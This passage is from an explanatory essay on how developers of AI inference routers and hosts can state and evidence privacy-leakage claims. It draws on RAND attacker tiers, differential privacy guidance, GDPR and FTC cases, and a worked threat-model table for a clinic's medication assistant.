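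Their default model assumes that the machines at both ends have not been compromised, which suits AI routers badly. Lazanski (2023) objects to this assumption in *A User-Focused Internet Threat Model*. Arkko and Farrell have also proposed changes to the guide, but they want them to be brief because everyone who writes an Internet standard has to apply it.

Cooper and colleagues wrote their privacy guide as a questionnaire, and its questions suit intermediaries better. They ask designers what information each party receives, whether the party needs to keep it, how long identifiers last, and what outside data someone could combine with them. They also ask whether users will have a contract or other relationship with whoever runs the intermediaries. Designers have to explain any default setting that isn't the system's most protective one. For example, the designer of a router that sends prompts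 to any host in its pool by default would have to explain that choice.

Neither guide covers how to judge a numerical promise. For differential privacy, the US standards institute NIST published *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025). According to NIST, the guidelines should help organisations assess vendors' claims, such as a promise that nobody could ever re-identify a person in a database.

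Near and Darais (2023) explain in their draft why stating ε alone is not enough. Two guarantees with the same ε and δ aren't directly comparable if one protects a single question and the other protects everything a patient ever asks. A buyer also needs to know whom the system trusts. In the central model, one party collects the raw data and adds noise before releasing results, while in the local model each person's device adds the noise first. If the clinic's router added the noise, the host would receive altered text, but the router would already have read the original. Near and Darais warn that a breach of the raw data nullifies the guarantee for that dataset, so the evidence has to cover how that data is stored and who can access it, as well as the mathematics.

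### Five tiers of attacker

"A determined attacker" could mean a student or an intelligence agency. RAND, an American research organisation, tried to make such phrases more precise in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), which sorts attacks into five operational capacity categories, OC1 to OC5, by the resources behind a single operation.

| Category | People | Time | Budget | Advantages at the start |
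|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One, with limited expertise | Days | Up to $1,000 | None |
| OC2 | One capable professional | Weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider | Months | Up to $1 million | Major infrastructure, or the insider's access |
| OC4 | 100 specialists | A year | Up to $10 million | State resources, including intercepted communications |
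| OC5 | 1,000 specialists, years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | Access that a state has built up over decades |

Each category includes the abilities of those below it. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reprinted the definitions unchanged and applied them to the theft of research ideas.

The budgets and staffing also apply to leakage in transit, because readers can use them to check what "limited resources" means. A warning about repetition applies too, because RAND's experts scored how likely one operation was to succeed, and the chance that somebody succeeds rises with the number of attempts. If each attempt has a 2 percent chance, 50 independent attempts have a 64 percent chance of at least one success. RAND also cautions against measuring security by the price of an attack, because a state that has already paid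 for a tool can reuse it at little extra cost.

Other parts of the framework apply less well to the clinic. RAND assumed the weights of a leading model fill terabytes, which makes their theft easier to detect or prevent. A one-terabyte file is about five billion times as large as a 200-byte question about lithium, so an alarm for large transfers would miss the question. The 2026 report is closer to the clinic's problem, since a research idea can leak through a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen. Its experts thought even an OC1 attacker could exploit exposed credentials and misconfigured systems. The break-ins at Phala and NEAR AI also began with basic mistakes.

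The categories mostly describe what an attacker needs to gain access, but many intermediaries already have it. A router needs no budget to read a question that a customer sends it. The board used in the DDRop attack costs less than $200, well within an OC1 budget, but someone has to plug it into the server. RAND puts insiders in OC3 because defending against them takes a comparable investment, but the category doesn't describe what a particular insider knows. For example, the technician whose sister-in-law takes lithium has a strong prior that a larger budget wouldn't provide. Developers who name a category in a leakage claim should therefore also state the attacker's position, prior knowledge and possible partners.

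### Matching evidence to assumptions

| Evidence | Assumption it can support | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Proof | An observer with a given view can learn only so much | The real system has an output or a delay that the proof omits |
| Attestation | The server runs the published software | The software has a flaw, or a thief has a signing key |
| Independent audit | The system worked as described when the auditors examined it | They missed something, or the provider has since changed it |
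| Attack testing | Known methods recover little | Someone finds a better method |
| Canaries | Nobody on the route is using stolen secrets | A thief reads the message but leaves the canary alone |
| Contract | The provider has a reason to keep its promise | A thief has signed nothing, and the customer may not notice a breach |
| Separate ownership | A relay and a gateway won't pool their records | The companies merge, share a supplier or receive the same court order |

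Many assumptions need more than one kind of evidence. For instance, an attestation is of little use without a review of the software it identifies. If the same company wrote the program, audited it and ran the attack tests, the audit and test results are less convincing than they look, because one misunderstanding could affect all three steps.

Attack testing is much more informative if the testers know how the defence works. The attack on shuffled hidden states, for example, depended on knowing the scheme. The number of attempts also matters, because 300 failures in a row are still compatible with a success rate of up to about 1 percent.

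No test can establish what an observer already believes, so a developer can either choose a measure that holds for every prior, such as maximal leakage or differential privacy, or report the result for several priors. If a claim depends on the observer's ignorance, the developer should state this, since they usually have no way to keep the observer ignorant.

### Adversaries in the law

Legal standards also contain threat models. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to information about an identifiable person. Under Recital 26, whether someone is identifiable depends on the "means reasonably likely to be used" to identify them, by the organisation that controls the data or by anyone else. Relevant factors include the cost and time of identification, the technology available and its likely development.

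This adversary is weaker than the one in a differential privacy proof but gets stronger as tools get cheaper. Lermen and colleagues' AI agent cost only a few dollars per attempt to identify forum users, so a company that called identification too expensive in 2020 may need to reassess. It is harder to say whether one technician's knowledge of his own family counts as a means "reasonably likely to be used".

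In *EDPS v SRB*, decided in September 2025, the EU's Court of Justice considered whether the same data can be personal for one holder but not another. The Single Resolution Board, which deals with failing banks, had collected comments from a bank's shareholders and creditors. It gave some to the consulting firm Deloitte, replacing names with code numbers that only the Board could match to them. The Court held that such comments could be personal data for the Board but not for Deloitte, if Deloitte had no reasonable means of identifying the commenters. But the Board's duty to tell commenters who would receive their data depended on whether the Board itself could identify them when it collected the comments.

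By the same reasoning, the patient's question might not be personal data for a host that can't identify her. The clinic knows who she is, so it would still have to tell her that the host receives her question.

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed adding a version of this relative approach to the GDPR's definition of personal data. In February 2026, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, and the EU's own data protection supervisor urged legislators to reject the change. They thought it went beyond the Court's decisions and would provide too little protection. A developer who relies on the narrower definition should check whether it has become law and date the claim.

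The Board had applied the "reasonably likely" test to AI models in its Opinion 28/2024. A model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if the chance of extracting anyone's data from it is insignificant, whether someone attacks the model directly or obtains the data through queries, even by accident. Regulators should consider outsiders who were never meant to have access and look for documented tests against known attacks such as membership inference and reconstruction. If the documentation doesn't support the developer's claim of anonymity, a regulator may find that the developer has failed to meet its accountability obligations.

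One test in American health privacy rules covers a different adversary, the "anticipated recipient" of the records. Records count as de-identified if an expert finds a very small risk that such a recipient could identify a patient using reasonably available information. Records can pass this test without protecting patients against a thief, who is not an anticipated recipient.

Under US law, whether an advertising claim is deceptive depends partly on how a reasonable customer would understand it. In November 2020, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accused the video-call company Zoom of misleading users since at least 2016 by promising end-to-end encryption. Zoom made this promise in guides for healthcare customers, among other places. According to the FTC, Zoom kept keys that could have let it access the content of customers' meetings. The encryption protected calls from outsiders on the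 network, but customers would have understood the promise to mean that calls were protected from Zoom as well.

Zoom settled without admitting the allegations or paying a fine. It agreed to stop misrepresenting its security and to have an outside assessor review its security programme every two years. Two of the five FTC commissioners dissented, partly because the settlement did nothing for affected customers. The FTC still brings such cases, and in 2025 it finalised an order against the web host GoDaddy over misleading security claims, which also requires regular outside assessments. That year the FTC's chairman warned technology companies that they could break the law by promising encryption and then weakening it for a foreign government.

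### The clinic's claim

The clinic wrote in its original notice, "Our assistant does not leak your questions." It could not have justified this claim, because its router and host both read every question.

Suppose it has since changed the system. The tablet now encrypts each question for a trusted execution environment (TEE) at the host, and the router forwards it unread. The assistant no longer searches the web. Every question travels in a block of the same size, as does every answer. The answer goes out exactly 30 seconds after the question arrives or, if it isn't ready, at 60 seconds. If the model needs longer still, the patient gets a message telling her to ask a nurse. The clinic can then write:

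| Part | Statement |
|---|---|
| Secret | The wording and topic of a patient's question, the answer, and the age and medicines that the assistant adds. The use of the tablet is not secret. |
| Observers | People on the Wi-Fi, the Internet provider, the router, and the host's staff and intruders. |
| Powers | They may know that a patient is at the clinic, record or alter all traffic, and share their records. They have up to OC3 resources. Those at the host may control all software outside the TEE. |
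| Excluded attacks | Physical tampering at the host, because the hardware can't reliably prevent it. State operations (OC4 and OC5), because the clinic can't afford to defend against them. A compromised tablet or someone reading its screen, because the patient needs to see the text. |
| Allowed leakage | All observers can learn when the tablet is in use, how many questions it sends and whether each answer took 30 or 60 seconds. The host can also see how hard its processor works. |
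| Measure and value | For observers outside the host, the choice of delay has a maximal leakage of at most 1 bit per question. The clinic has no figure for what the host can infer from processor activity. |
| Evidence | The tablet checks an attestation before sending anything. An outside firm has reviewed the software version that the tablet accepts. Testers who knew the design recorded 3,000 exchanges and found no other sizes or delays. |
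| Period | 1 January to 30 June 2027, for the reviewed version only. The encryption uses post-quantum methods to protect recordings for longer, but nobody can guarantee how long. |
| Withdrawal | The chip maker reports a flaw that works without physical access, someone uses a canary, a test finds another size or delay, or the host installs software that nobody has reviewed. |

If each question leaks 1 bit, an outside observer's chance of guessing a patient's diagnosis can rise from 1% to at most 2% after one question and at most 32% after five. If that seems too high, the clinic can send every answer after 60 seconds, which removes this leak but makes everyone wait longer.

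The technician who suspects that a patient is his sister-in-law works at the host, and the table also shows that the clinic has excluded the attack he is best placed to carry out. A contract that requires locked racks and two people for every repair would reduce the risk, but the clinic would still need the exclusion.

### The assumption that carries the most weight

The clinic can find its most important assumption by supposing that each one fails in turn. If the fixed delays fail, someone on the Wi-Fi can guess the topic more accurately while in range. If the router turns malicious, it can block or count questions but still can't read them. A technician who tampers with one server can read whatever passes through it.

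The claim depends most on the assumption that the reviewed software inside the TEE does not leak any questions. If an intruder can exploit a flaw in it, as happened at NEAR AI, every patient's full question may be exposed, and the attestation will still look correct. At 40 questions each working day, four months of unnoticed access would expose about 3,500 questions. Rescorla and Korver ask for particular care where the compromise of one system could undermine everything that depends on it.

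The evidence for this assumption is also fairly weak. A review can miss a flaw, as four reviews of Venice's code did, and model-serving software changes every few weeks. A second review would help, as would reducing the amount of code that handles questions.

The clinic should decide in advance what to do if the assumption fails. It needs a switch on the tablet that stops all requests to the host, and a substitute such as a small model on its own machines or a telephone line to a pharmacist. If the assumption does fail, the clinic should withdraw its whole claim about the host, but it could keep its claim about people on the Wi-Fi, which doesn't depend on the host's software. It should also work out which days the flaw affected and tell the patients who used the tablet on those days. In the EU, it would normally have 72 hours after learning of a breach to notify the regulator.

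### Objections

Such a statement costs money, and a small clinic can't hire a firm to review server software. The host could pay for one review that all its customers cite, so each clinic would only need to describe its own tablet and network. Standard wording would also help. At the World Wide Web Consortium, which sets web standards, Onofri (2025) described work on a threat model with ready-made text for developers to adapt. Leaving out powerful adversaries saves money too. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found that protection against OC1 and OC2 attackers mostly extends ordinary good practice, whereas protection against states could require isolated buildings and limits on staff travel. The repeated reviews are still expensive, and a host that can't afford them should make a smaller claim.

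A published list of assumptions might also help attackers. Rescorla and Korver reproduce a similar, older dispute about whether mail servers should announce which software they run. Supporters of disclosure said it was far better to secure a server than to hope that hiding its software would conceal known flaws. The same argument applies to most of the entries in the clinic's table, since an attacker can learn the packet sizes by watching the tablet and the limits of the hardware from published research. It doesn't apply to an unpatched flaw or the layout of the host's guardrooms. RAND accepts that companies hold some security information they can't responsibly publish. They can show it to an auditor under a confidentiality agreement and publish the auditor's conclusion, though customers then have to trust the auditor.

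Few patients will read a nine-part statement before asking about their medicine, but the developer of the clinic's app, its insurer and a regulator might, and they can act on what they find. A statement would probably change little if nobody checked it. Another RAND report, on security rules in fields such as nuclear power and health care, lists verification and enforcement among the four foundations of an effective regime. For patients, the clinic could put a short notice beside the tablet: "People on our network can tell that someone is using this tablet, but they can't read your question. Another company's computers answer it, and a technician who tampered with them might be able to read it."
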